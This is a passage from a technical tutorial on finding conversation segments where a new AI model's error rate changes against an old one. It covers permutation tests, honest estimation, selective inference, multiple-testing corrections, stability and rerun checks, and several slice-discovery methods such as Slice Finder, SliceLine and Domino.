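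If the new model were 3 points worse on every kind of conversation, the first test could give a low p-value even though no segment stood out. The second test usually would not, because shuffling the paired differences keeps the 3-point change and only breaks the link between the differences and the attributes. The second test is therefore better suited to a tree that looks for uneven changes. If users contribute several conversations each, the shuffling has to keep each user's conversations together.

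Shuffling each model's errors separately would be a mistake because it breaks up the pairs. In the running example, about 7% of the shuffled pairs would be flips, compared with 4% of the real ones. The shuffled searches would be too noisy, so real changes would look less unusual than they are.

Testing for an uneven effect is harder when each user sees only one model. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) explains that the size of the common effect is then unknown, so the test has to allow for it. Doing so could make real differences harder to detect, although the test remained competitive with popular alternatives in the paper's experiments. Paired differences avoid the problem because each difference already includes the common change.

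A low p-value also doesn't necessarily show that a group's average changed. *ATHOS* (2026), which tests overlapping groups of patients, distinguishes a treatment that changes someone's outcome from one that changes the group's average. A treatment could double the spread of outcomes without changing the average, and a test of "no effect on anyone" could correctly reject that hypothesis. Similarly, a new model might give more very safe responses and more very unsafe ones, with the same average severity.

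The main drawback of a permutation null is computing time, since 1,000 shuffles require 1,000 more searches. The searches need no new model responses, so this is practical for a tree with a few dozen attributes. But the test gives only a p-value, so the developer still needs another method to estimate the size of the change.

### Using all the data for both steps

With paired data, the developer can avoid setting aside an estimation set by growing the tree on whether each pair flipped, without looking at the direction, and then using the directions to test the leaves. *Discovering Effect Modification in an Observational Study of Surgical Mortality* (2016) explains why this works for matched pairs of patients. If the treatment has no effect, swapping which patient in a pair was treated reverses the sign of the difference in their outcomes but not its size. A tree grown only on the sizes would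 be the same after any swap, so the signs can still be used for a valid test.

In the running example, 12% of long non-English pairs and 6.5% of English medical pairs flip, compared with 3% elsewhere. A tree grown on flips could therefore find both groups, although it would split in a different order. If it isolated them exactly, the developer could test each group using all 12,000 pairs. Long non-English conversations would have 60 worsened pairs and 12 improved ones, while English medical conversations would have about 38 worsened and 86 improved. Both results would be significant after correction, with p-values below 0.001.

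This tree has no basis for separating groups that differ only in the direction of change, such as one segment where 3% of pairs worsened and another where 3% improved. The test also assumes no effect on any pair, so the warning about averages in *ATHOS* applies here too.

Selective inference, a more general approach, uses all the data for both choosing and measuring, then adjusts the result for the choice. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld and colleagues do this for CART by working out which differences between the two sides of a split would still lead the tree to make that split. They vary the difference, hold the rest of the data fixed, and calculate what the algorithm would choose. In one of their examples, the split appears whenever the difference is between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. They then compare the actual difference only with chance results inside those ranges, because nobody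 would have tested that split if the difference had fallen outside them.

Their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in simulations. But the intervals can be extremely wide when a small change in the data would have produced a different tree. Their method also assumes normally distributed data with a known, constant variance. Paired differences take only three values when each model responds once, and in the running example their variance is almost four times as high in long non-English conversations as in short ones.

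More recent work has relaxed some of these limits:

- Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, add a little random noise to each split's score. The tree then depends less on tiny differences in the data. In simulations with 200 observations, this made the intervals much shorter than those from *Tree-Values* with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.
- Nakamura's method for pruned trees in clinical trials allows the variance to differ between patients, but still requires it to be known. Compared with an honest tree that used half the data for each step, its typical interval for the first split could be shorter, while intervals deeper in the tree could be much wider.
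- Nakamura (2026), in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes*, gives an exact test for yes-or-no outcomes. With 400 observations and a true gap of 40 percentage points at the third level of the tree, the test detected the gap in 51% to 71% of the cases where the tree reached the right place. Counting the cases where it didn't, the success rate was 11% to 21%.
- *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) randomly perturbs the estimated effects in all the candidate groups and repeats the selection each time. If the data also generated the list of candidates, its guarantee applies only to the choice from that list.

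Honest estimation is usually the better choice for a developer with plenty of conversations. It needs no special software and works even if the developer explored the growing set informally, whereas selective inference requires specifying exactly how the data led to the segment. Selective inference is more attractive when inputs are scarce, for example when experts have to write the prompts.

### The final estimates in the running example

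The developer can now apply the four-leaf tree to the 3,000 pairs in the estimation set. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by four, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leaf | Pairs | Change (points) | 95% interval | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English, six or more turns | 150 | +8.0 | 2.6 to 13.4 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Non-English, under six turns | 450 | 0.0 | −1.6 to 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
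| English, medical | 480 | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 | 0.031 | 0.12 |
| English, other | 1,920 | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The developer can report that the new model makes more errors in long non-English conversations. The best estimate is 8 more per hundred, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13. This result is based on only 18 flips, 15 worse and 3 better, so the developer should check it with an exact test that treats each flip as a coin toss. That test gives a corrected p-value of 0.03, which is weaker evidence but still significant. The developer can't conclude that errors rose in every language or that the number of turns caused the rise.

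The result for English medical conversations is less certain. The measured error rate fell by 2.5 points, which may be a real improvement, but the corrected interval runs from −5.4 to +0.4, so the data are also compatible with no change. The developer would be wrong to report either as established.

The flat pooled score doesn't prove the improvement either. The regression in long non-English conversations adds only 0.4 points to the pooled error rate, which the estimation set measures to within about 0.7 points, so the total could look flat without an improvement elsewhere.

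The developer should publish all four rows, because publishing only the significant ones would reintroduce selection bias. Over many repetitions of this example, the honest estimates for long non-English conversations would average 8 points, but those that passed the corrected test would average 9.5. For English medical conversations, the average improvement would be 2.5 points across all estimates and 3.7 among those that passed.

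### Raising an alarm and asserting a finding

Correcting for the number of leaves tested can hide real harm. With the correction for four leaves, the test would detect the 8-point regression in about 66% of estimation sets, compared with 83% without it. In the other third, a developer who treated "not significant" as "safe" would overlook a large increase in errors.

The developer can avoid this by using a looser threshold for investigating a possible problem than for claiming that it exists. For example, the developer could investigate any leaf whose error rate rises with a one-sided p-value below 0.10, uncorrected for the number of leaves, but claim a problem only if the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

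| | Alarm | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the 8-point regression | 95% | 66% |
| Chance of at least one false result if nothing changed in any leaf | 34% | 5% at most |

About a third of harmless updates would raise a false alarm under this rule. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads someone to read the flipped responses and test more conversations of the same kind, but it would be far too high if every alarm led to a public claim that the new model was worse. The developer should set both thresholds before seeing the results, and can make the alarm more sensitive for more serious kinds of harm.

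An alarm also makes the next test easier. If the developer collects new data for one suspicious segment, they test only one hypothesis and don't need to correct for the other leaves.

### When one leaf changed and another did not

A significant change in one leaf and no significant change in another doesn't show that the two leaves differ. Before correction, the improvement on English medical conversations is significant, and the estimated change in short non-English conversations is zero. The difference between these changes is 2.5 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 5.3 and a p-value of 0.08, so the data don't establish that the update helped one group more than the other.

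The same issue arose in a more recent aspirin trial, described in *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*. Among healthy older people, aspirin had no significant effect on ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel. But among participants aged 85 and over, there were 14 strokes with aspirin and 24 with placebo, and the 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.25 to 0.99. A test of whether the effect differed between age groups gave a p-value of 0.15, and the researchers discounted the apparent benefit in the oldest group.

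A developer who wants to claim that two leaves differ should test the difference directly:

z = (D₁ − D₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Comparing long and short non-English conversations gives z = 8.0 / √(2.75² + 0.82²) = 2.8, with a p-value of 0.005. This supports the tree's split on the number of turns.

The developer can also test all the leaves together. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) describes a test of whether every subgroup has the same effect. It combines each subgroup's difference from the overall effect into one statistic. A standard test of this kind on the four honest estimates gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the update did not affect all four groups equally, although the test doesn't identify which ones differ.

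## Checking whether a segment repeats and what it describes

The honest estimate of an 8-point rise for long non-English conversations can be correct even if a second growing set would have led the tree to a different rule, such as one that requires five or more turns or excludes conversations about medicine. The developer would then know that errors rose somewhere in this region of the data, but not exactly which conversations were affected.

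Three checks help show whether a segment would appear again. Each varies something different, so a segment can pass one and fail another.

| Check | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Regrow the tree on resampled data | How often each recorded conversation counts | Every response and grade |
| Run both models again | The responses | The conversations |
| Collect new conversations that fit the description | The conversations and the responses | The description |

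### Regrowing the tree

The cheapest check is to repeat the search on slightly different samples:

1. Draw users at random from the growing set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample has as many users as the original. Some users will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all. This is called bootstrapping. Resample the pruning set in the same way.
2. Grow and prune a new tree with the same attributes, minimum leaf size and penalty.
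3. Run the original growing conversations through the new tree, and find the new leaf that best matches each original leaf.
4. Repeat this about 100 times, and record the overlap, the attributes and the cut points each time.

This check does not use the estimation set. The developer should also compare the trees' leaves rather than their questions, because a tree that splits on language and then length can produce the same leaf as one that splits on length and then language. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes measures like this, which estimate the chance that two trees place a random example in equivalent regions.

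For a single leaf, *Using Decision Trees for Interpretable Supervised Clustering* (2023) suggests a simple score: the share of the leaf's members that land in the matching leaf of the new tree. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* uses a stricter measure. It takes every pair made up of one member of the leaf and any other input, and calculates

similarity = B / (B + F + S)

B is the number of pairs that share a leaf in both trees, F the number that share one only in the first tree, and S the number that share one only in the second. The full index averages this over all leaves of both trees, weighting each leaf equally so that a large stable leaf can't mask a small unstable one.

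The table shows both measures for the 300 long non-English conversations in the growing set when a tree misses the exact segment in each of two ways described earlier.

| What the new tree does | Members in the matching leaf | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on topic first and isolates only the 240 that aren't medical | 80% | 0.61 |
| Adds 200 shorter conversations to the leaf | 100% | 0.60 |

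The simple score stays at 100% when the leaf takes in 200 extra conversations, even though the description becomes much less precise. The pair measure falls in both cases.

Deeper splits are usually less stable. In simulations where the true groups needed two levels of splits, *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* found that trees with three or four levels varied much more in the attributes they used. The paper also randomly divided data from an HIV trial in half 100 times. With ordinary causal trees, no attribute appeared in more than 82% of the divisions. When a more flexible model smoothed the data first, the trees used the same two attributes, body weight and the count of one type of immune cell, in over 94%. Paired data should be easier to work with than data from this trial, in which each patient received only one treatment.

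A stable split can still be false. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (Kuriabov, Tong and Li, 2026) analyzed the same HIV trial. Standard tests found no sign that the treatment effect varied between patients, but several tree methods still reported subgroups. The trial compared several treatments, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, but it shows why stability can't replace a significance test.

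Regrowing the tree on resampled data can show that a segment is fragile but not that it is real, because every resample comes from the same data, including any chance patterns in them. If someone resampled the patients in the heart attack trial described earlier, aspirin would still look worse for those born under Gemini or Libra in more than 99% of the resamples.

### Why rankings change

Developers often want to know which segment is worst, but this is one of the least reliable results of a search. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. It measured how much the models' AUCs differed in each of 158 patient groups chosen in advance, such as people aged 80 or over with a heart diagnosis. The validation and test sets each contained about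 50,600 admissions.

The group rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.032, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models were the same in both sets and nobody had searched for the groups, so neither retraining nor selection bias explains the low correlation.

The figure may exaggerate the instability, because the two rankings used different measures. The validation ranking used only the gap in AUC, while the test ranking used an index that also included the group's death rate. Many groups would probably have changed places even if the measures had been the same, because most groups were too small. Of the 156 groups for which Adu Bonsu could calculate a required sample size, only 57 had enough patients. These 57 included 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

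The broad pattern was more dependable than the order of the groups. Nine groups in the test set had gaps clearly larger than the study's minimum, and eight of them included a heart diagnosis. The 581 heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, at 0.307 (95% interval 0.218 to 0.397). The index for all 3,386 heart patients was lower, at 0.193, but its interval was much narrower (0.163 to 0.223). The eight groups overlap, so they aren't separate confirmations, but a developer who saw this pattern would do better to investigate heart patients in general than the oldest ones.

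The index also ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals. Some of that range must be noise, since a hospital needed only 50 test patients to be included. Still, a segment found in one product or region may not exist in another, so the developer should check it separately in each.

### Running both models again

Resampling reuses the same responses, so it can't show what would happen if the models answered again. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (Al Hamidi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning a comparison between two versions of an AI agent that answers questions about videos. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the same six basic tools. One also had five tools that each combined several of the basic ones. The researchers ran both versions on the same 1,283 questions, then repeated the comparison with the same settings.

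The table shows how much more accurate the version with extra tools was, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean it did better.

| Questions | Number | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,283 | +7.33 | −4.05 |
| Short videos | 681 | +5.14 | −1.62 |
| Long videos | 602 | +9.80 | −6.76 |
| Visual | 932 | +8.91 | −4.61 |
| Verbal | 75 | +2.67 | −1.33 |

Both overall results were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. The effect also reversed in all 11 subgroups examined. These subgroups came from dividing the same questions in four ways, so the reversals mostly reflect a single overall shift. Some reversals were also tiny, such as the one for verbal questions, where a net gain of two correct answers became a net loss of one.

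A tree grown on the first run could have indicated that the extra tools helped most with long videos, while the second run would have suggested that they did the most harm there. Either result would be easy to explain convincingly.

The standard error within each run was only about 1.2 points, compared with a change of 11.4 points between runs. Independent random variation between responses can't explain such a large change, because the standard error already includes it. Something must have affected many responses in the same run. For example, the provider may have changed the hosted model, or the agent's web searches may have returned different results. Al Hamidi and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they ruled out some explanations because the questions and extra tools were the same in both runs, and graders from four model families all found the reversal.

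Resampling the questions from the first run could not have revealed the problem, because all the responses were produced under the same conditions. Repeating each question several times on the same day might have missed it too. The clinical rankings, by contrast, changed even though the models stayed the same, so rerunning those models on the same patients would not have shown that the rankings were unstable. A developer therefore needs both new runs and new inputs.

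The study covers only two runs of one pair of agents, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Fewer things can vary between runs when a chatbot writes one response without tools, but the provider could still change the model or its settings.

To reduce the risk, the developer should send each input to the old and new models at about the same time, so that any shared disturbance affects both. The developer should also record the exact model versions and, where possible, save the tools' results for reuse. After measuring the change in each leaf, the developer can run the estimation set again on another day and calculate for each input

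zᵢ = dᵢ(first run) − dᵢ(second run)

If the average of zᵢ in a leaf differs from zero by much more than its standard error, the change in that leaf depends on the run. The developer should then find out what differed between the runs before reporting the segment. Similar results from two runs are reassuring, but they cover only one set of inputs.

### When people describe the segment

A leaf has an exact rule, but the rule may not be very informative. A developer who reads the worsened conversations in the leaf for long, non-English conversations might conclude that the new model forgets instructions from early in the conversation. That description covers different conversations from the leaf, so the leaf's honest estimate doesn't apply to it.

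An earlier experiment suggests that such descriptions are often wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied an image model that detects objects such as trains and giraffes. They used two algorithms that group similar images on which a model makes many errors, and made groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. They showed 15 computer science students 20 images from each group and asked them to describe where the model performed badly.

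The students wrote 180 descriptions. For 136 of these, the researchers found at least 15 matching images, whether or not the model had made an error on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than its accuracy on images of the same object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino (algorithm) | 73% |
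| PlaneSpot (algorithm) | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Some of the descriptions counted as incorrect may have identified smaller drops in accuracy, since the threshold was high. But descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Among the algorithms' groups, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. The three students who looked at each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups.

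Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms are partly responsible, because they look for errors. If a model fails on a few photos of broccoli on pizza, an algorithm may show mostly those failures, even if the model handles most such photos well. A developer who reads only worsened pairs creates the same problem, because many of the other conversations that fit the description may have stayed the same or improved.

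### Finding everything that fits

To test a description, the developer needs all the inputs that fit it, or a random sample of them, from data not used to write the description. A keyword search is rarely enough. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried to find hotel reviews about location. Searching for the word "location" found only 6% of them, and searching for a longer list of phrases found 65%.

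Their alternative, called semantic slicing, turns the description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every input. For the description above, the question could be "Does the user give an early instruction that should affect later replies?" As with any attribute taken from the text, the labeling model's input should end at the last user message.

Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of the method on 26 groups of texts whose members were already known. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected texts that belong in the group with the share of the group that the method finds. The average score rose from 63% with a simple question and no examples to 76% when a person helped write the question and the model saw eight labeled examples. Labeling 6,000 texts cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per group, compared with an estimated $432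 for human workers. The models in the study are old, so current ones may be more accurate.

Rare groups were often harder. In a collection of online comments, where each group made up less than 3% of the texts, the best version averaged only 59%. A small rate of false matches matters much more when there are few real matches. If a description fits 0.5% of conversations and the labeling model also accepts 1% of the rest, two thirds of the selected conversations won't fit it.

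False matches usually make a change look smaller, just as unaffected conversations in a leaf do. The developer should therefore have a person check a sample of both the "yes" and "no" answers before running the models.

The developer also needs to decide in advance what counts as confirmation. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, look for attributes associated with a model's errors and report one only if the difference has the same direction in new examples and is at least 10 points. When they shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, this requirement reduced the chance of reporting at least one false pattern from 11.0% to 3.3% on one set of questions and from 23.0% to 8.5% on another.

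The requirement can also reject real patterns when there are few examples. With 80 examples to find patterns and 80 to confirm them, the method confirmed a real 15-point difference in fewer than 9% of simulations. The true difference had to be about 36 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. Failing to confirm a segment in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. For a change as large as the one in the running example, the earlier calculation suggests collecting at least 139 new pairs.

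### Why a segment is not a cause

Even if a segment repeats in new data, the attributes that define it may not be responsible for the change. *Improving subgroup analysis using methods to extend inferences to specific target populations* (2024) gives an example based on a cancer drug trial. Age changes the drug's effect, and the men and women in the trial differ in age, so the effect also differs between men and women. A tree given data on sex but not age would split on sex, although sex itself doesn't change the drug's effect.

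Recording more attributes helps but doesn't solve the problem. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) explains that an indirect sign of a strong influence can stand out more than a direct measure of a weaker one. So a tree may split on the indirect sign first.

Several confirmed segments can also have the same explanation. Repantis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to find codes in documents that contained several linked tables. Their method confirmed six segments, five of which involved questions with a long chain of lookups. One of the five was "long chain and flattened formatting", with an error rate of 57.5%, compared with 29.2% for all other questions. But the error rate for long-chain questions in general was 65%, so there was no sign that flattened formatting made these questions harder.

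The developer in the running example can make similar comparisons with the existing data. Short non-English conversations did not get worse, and neither did long English ones, so neither language nor length alone explains the rise. Medical conversations are equally common in every language, so that topic is an unlikely explanation. But the combination of language and length could still reflect a factor that nobody recorded, such as a more specific topic, poorly translated text or a mistake by the grader.

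### Changing one attribute at a time

The developer can separate these explanations by creating versions of the same conversation that differ in only one respect and having both models answer every version.

| Possible explanation | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Translate the conversation into English | Topic, meaning and number of turns |
| Poor translation | Have a native speaker rewrite any translated text | Language, meaning and number of turns |
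| Number of turns | Combine the user's messages into fewer turns | Language and information |
| Amount of text | Add or remove irrelevant text | Language, request and number of turns |
| Topic | Replace the request with one on another subject | Language, difficulty and number of turns |
| Earlier replies by the old model | Let each model write its own earlier replies | The user's messages |
| Grader error | Have bilingual reviewers grade the responses | The responses |

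In a replayed conversation, the new model continues from replies that the old model wrote, and longer conversations contain more of these replies. The rise in errors might therefore come from how the developer ran the test, and might not appear when the new model handles a conversation from the start.

For each change to the conversation, the developer calculates

effect of the change = average of [dᵢ(original version) − dᵢ(changed version)]

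This requires four responses per conversation because each model has to answer both versions. Testing only the new model would show where it makes errors but not where the update added them.

If the rise disappears in English, language is a likely explanation, but translation may also have removed slang or clarified a request. The developer can check this by translating the English version back into the original language. If the rise returns, the language probably matters, and if it doesn't, something lost in translation may be responsible. The developer can also translate long English conversations into the affected languages and check whether the rise appears there.

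The developer should vary the number of turns in the same way, because language and length seem to matter together in the original data. This means creating all four combinations of English or non-English and long or short. If only the long non-English version gets worse, changing either attribute will remove the rise, so it would be wrong to name just one as the cause.

Because the conversations stay the same, grader error could create a false rise only if the grader makes different errors on the new model's responses, perhaps because they are longer or include more English words. Bilingual reviewers who don't know which model wrote each response can regrade the responses to check whether the rise remains.

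The developer should run these tests on a random sample of conversations from the whole segment, not only on the worsened pairs. Many worsened pairs are chance flips that won't happen again, so their results would look better on a second run even if the developer changed nothing. The sample should also come from new data, because the developer has already used the estimation set to measure the segment.

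Some attributes are difficult to separate even with matched prompts. Translating a Portuguese question about Brazilian tax law into English changes the language but not the subject. If the rise remains in English, the new model may have become worse at the subject rather than the language. The developer could test that by asking about another country's tax law in Portuguese.

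## Choosing between a tree and other ways to search for segments

A decision tree's leaves have short descriptions and don't overlap, so the results are easy to read. But real problems can overlap, and a tree can't show two overlapping segments in full.

Suppose a different update raises the error rate by 4 points in all conversations with six or more turns, and by another 4 points in all medical conversations. With the same mix of conversations as in the running example, the tree would split on length first, because that split has a slightly higher gain than splitting on topic (3.0 compared with 2.6). It would then have to separate the medical conversations twice, once in each branch.

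| Leaf | Share of inputs | Change in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more turns, medical | 5% | +8 |
| Six or more turns, other | 20% | +4 |
| Under six turns, medical | 15% | +4 |
| Under six turns, other | 60% | 0 |

No leaf contains all the medical conversations, so the developer has to notice that two leaves share a problem. Each leaf also has less data than the whole segment. If pruning removed the topic split from one branch, the problem would seem to affect only the other branch.

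A tree can still be informative. In *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022) used one to compare two classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They gave each input a share of the AUC, based on how often the classifier ranks that input correctly against inputs with the opposite label, and trained the tree to predict the difference between the two classifiers' shares. The more complex classifier had a higher AUC (0.88 versus 0.79), but the simpler one did better on married people under 32.5 with more than 8.5 years of education.

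Most of the alternatives below look for groups where one model makes many errors. To compare two models, the developer usually replaces the error with the paired difference, though some methods need further changes. The alternatives replace only the search, so the final measurement still needs an estimation set unless the developer named the segments in advance.

### Segments named in advance

The simplest alternative is to list the segments before seeing any results. Because the results then can't influence which segments are chosen, the developer can measure each one on all 12,000 pairs and correct only for the number of segments on the list.

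This gives the developer much more statistical power. With ten segments on the list, a Bonferroni-corrected test would detect the 8-point rise in long non-English conversations more than 99% of the time, and the improvement on English medical conversations about 93% of the time. With a four-leaf tree and an estimation set of 3,000 pairs, those chances drop to 66% and 37%, even if the tree always finds the right groups.

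But the list includes only segments the developer thought of. If it included language but not language combined with conversation length, the developer would miss that the rise comes only from long conversations. A developer can use both methods by listing the groups that matter most, such as children or people asking about self-harm, and growing a tree to look for others. It is best to measure the listed segments last, so their results can't influence how the developer grows the tree.

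### Searching combinations of attributes

Several tools search for segments that are allowed to overlap. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe, works as follows:

1. List every segment that one attribute can define, such as "non-English".
2. Compare each segment with all the inputs outside it by calculating an effect size.
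3. If the effect size is above a chosen threshold, test the difference for significance, and keep the segment if it passes.
4. Add a second attribute to each segment that didn't qualify, and repeat.

The effect size is the difference between the two averages relative to the variation between individual inputs:

effect size = √2 × (D_S − D_R) / √(s_S² + s_R²)

Here S is the segment and R is the rest of the data. Chung and colleagues point out that the same search can compare two models if the loss is the new model's loss minus the old model's.

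The effect-size threshold has to be chosen carefully for paired differences, because random flips increase the variation and so reduce the effect size. In the running example, the effect size is 0.12 for non-English conversations, 0.08 for conversations with six or more turns, and 0.31 for the combination. With a threshold of 0.2, Slice Finder would reject the two single attributes and then find the combination. With 0.4, the value used in several of the paper's experiments, it would miss an 8-point regression.

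Chung and colleagues compared this search with a tree on census data, looking for people whose income a classifier predicted badly. The search's top five segments each needed only one attribute, such as "married" or "husband", but three of them (married people, husbands and wives) contained largely the same people. The tree also found married people, but its other four segments needed at least four conditions each, and two of them contained only five and seven people. The comparison left out significance testing, so some of the small segments may be due to chance.

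Slice Finder stops once it has found the requested number of segments, so it may never reach a worse one that needs more attributes. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the segments with the highest scores:

score = α × (segment error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (N / segment size − 1)

The weight α determines how much the error rate matters compared with the size. Adding an attribute to a segment can't increase its size or its total number of errors, so SliceLine can calculate the highest score that any smaller group within the segment could reach and skip those groups if that score is too low. It searched combinations of up to six attributes in 192 million rows in less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

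This shortcut fails for paired differences because improved pairs have negative values, so removing them from a segment increases its total. The formula also divides by the overall rate, which here would be the overall change, and that is zero in the running example. The developer can avoid both problems by scoring worsened pairs as 1 and all others as 0, then running a separate search for improved pairs. In the search for worsened pairs, long non-English conversations would score 2.8 with α at 0.95, the usual value in the paper's experiments. With α at 0.5 they would score −7.5, and SliceLine would not report them because it reports only segments with positive scores. The developer also has to check the net change in each segment, because the score for worsened pairs ignores improved ones.

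*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, a tool that lists every combination of attributes that is common enough and measures how far the model's behavior in each group differs from its overall behavior. Negative values are not a problem, because the list depends only on how common each combination is.

It also divides the difference among the attributes using Shapley values, which average each attribute's contribution over every order in which the attributes could be added. In the running example, language adds 2.0 points when added first and 6.8 when added after length, so its share of the 8-point rise is the average, 4.4 points. Length gets the other 3.6, though these shares don't show what caused the rise.

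A complete list of combinations can be repetitive. For example, long non-English medical conversations also got worse by 8 points, so specifying the topic adds nothing. The PyPI page for *DivExplorer* describes an option that removes a combination if a simpler version of it has almost the same difference.

Growing many small trees is a compromise between one tree and a full search. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023) uses FreaAI to find errors. FreaAI grows a separate tree for each combination of one, two or three attributes, which makes 1,350 trees for 20 attributes. Leaves from different trees can overlap, and several thousand may have unusually high error rates. Ackerman and colleagues got their best overall results by repeatedly adding the leaf that best covered inputs not already included.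 To compare two models, the developer would instead grow regression trees on the paired difference.

### Forests

A forest is a collection of hundreds of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each split in a tree can use only a random selection of the attributes. The forest averages the trees' predictions for a conversation, so its prediction depends much less on chance splits than a single tree's does.

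A forest grown on paired differences estimates the change in error for each conversation, but it doesn't return any groups. It is a good choice when errors rise gradually, such as by a little with each extra turn, because a single tree would approximate that rise with a few abrupt steps. It is also useful if the developer plans to keep sending the riskiest conversations to the old model, since that requires only a prediction for each conversation.

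To check the forest, the developer can sort the estimation set by predicted change and calculate the actual average change among, say, the 5% with the highest predictions. If the developer needs a description, they can then fit one small tree to the forest's predictions. This kind of smoothing made trees more consistent in the HIV trial.

### Clustering text or images

All these methods need recorded attributes. If none of the recorded attributes are useful, the developer can convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content, and look for clusters.

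Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, weren't the first to do this, but later researchers adopted their method and tests as a standard for comparison. Domino has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs into embeddings, using a model trained to give an image and its caption similar numbers.
2. Find clusters of inputs that have similar embeddings, the same correct labels and the same predictions from the classifier.
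3. Compare each cluster's average embedding with the embeddings of thousands of phrases, and use the closest phrase as its description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in 1,235 cases where they already knew a group on which the classifier did badly. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. They warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security. Because Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known groups, a search that finds no problem doesn't show that none exists.

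Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, improved on these results by searching directly for a group with both high error and similar members. They link each input to its nearest neighbors and give it a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximize

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is one of i's nearest neighbors and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of similarity. The inputs with the highest weights form the group. On the three types of problem in Domino's benchmark, an average of 47% to 61% of this method's ten highest-ranked inputs belonged to the known group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino.

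The developer can compare two models with this method by replacing the loss with the paired difference. The developer sets the size of the group in advance, and the method returns a group of that size even if nothing has changed. With Domino, the developer could replace the labels and predictions with a record of whether each pair worsened, improved or stayed the same.

As with any other attribute, the developer should compute the embeddings without using the responses under test. On the estimation set, the developer should also assign inputs to clusters by their embeddings alone, because using the flips as well would exaggerate the measured change. The developer should test the cluster's description separately, since people often misinterpret such groups.

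### Hierarchies of skills

A language model can supply attributes that nobody recorded. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to describe the skill that each test question requires. It converts the descriptions into embeddings and repeatedly divides them into smaller clusters until each contains a single question. The language model then summarizes every cluster, starting with the smallest. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was 75.1% accurate on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% accurate on geometry problems that involve trigonometry.

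This hierarchy looks like a decision tree, but EvalTree builds it from the questions without using the results. The same hierarchy therefore works for any pair of models, but it may not match the pattern of changes. If errors rose only in long non-English conversations, they would probably be spread over many skills, and no cluster would stand out.

EvalTree reports a cluster when the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level both in the cluster and in all of its sufficiently large subdivisions. To find changes, the developer would replace this test with one that compares the numbers of worsened and improved pairs. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of clusters they test, so the developer should measure the chosen clusters again on the estimation set. The developer can easily place a new question by choosing the nearest cluster center at each level of the hierarchy.

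### Comparing two models word by word

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, designed their method specifically to compare two language models. Instead of grading responses, it measures how well each model predicts existing text:

1. Record the probability that each model gives to every word in the text.
2. Represent each word by a 768-number embedding of the word in context, plus the two probabilities. Increase the weight of the probabilities so that the embedding doesn't swamp them.
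3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct these lists of numbers from a small number of features. This one has 3,000 features and uses about 50 of them per word.
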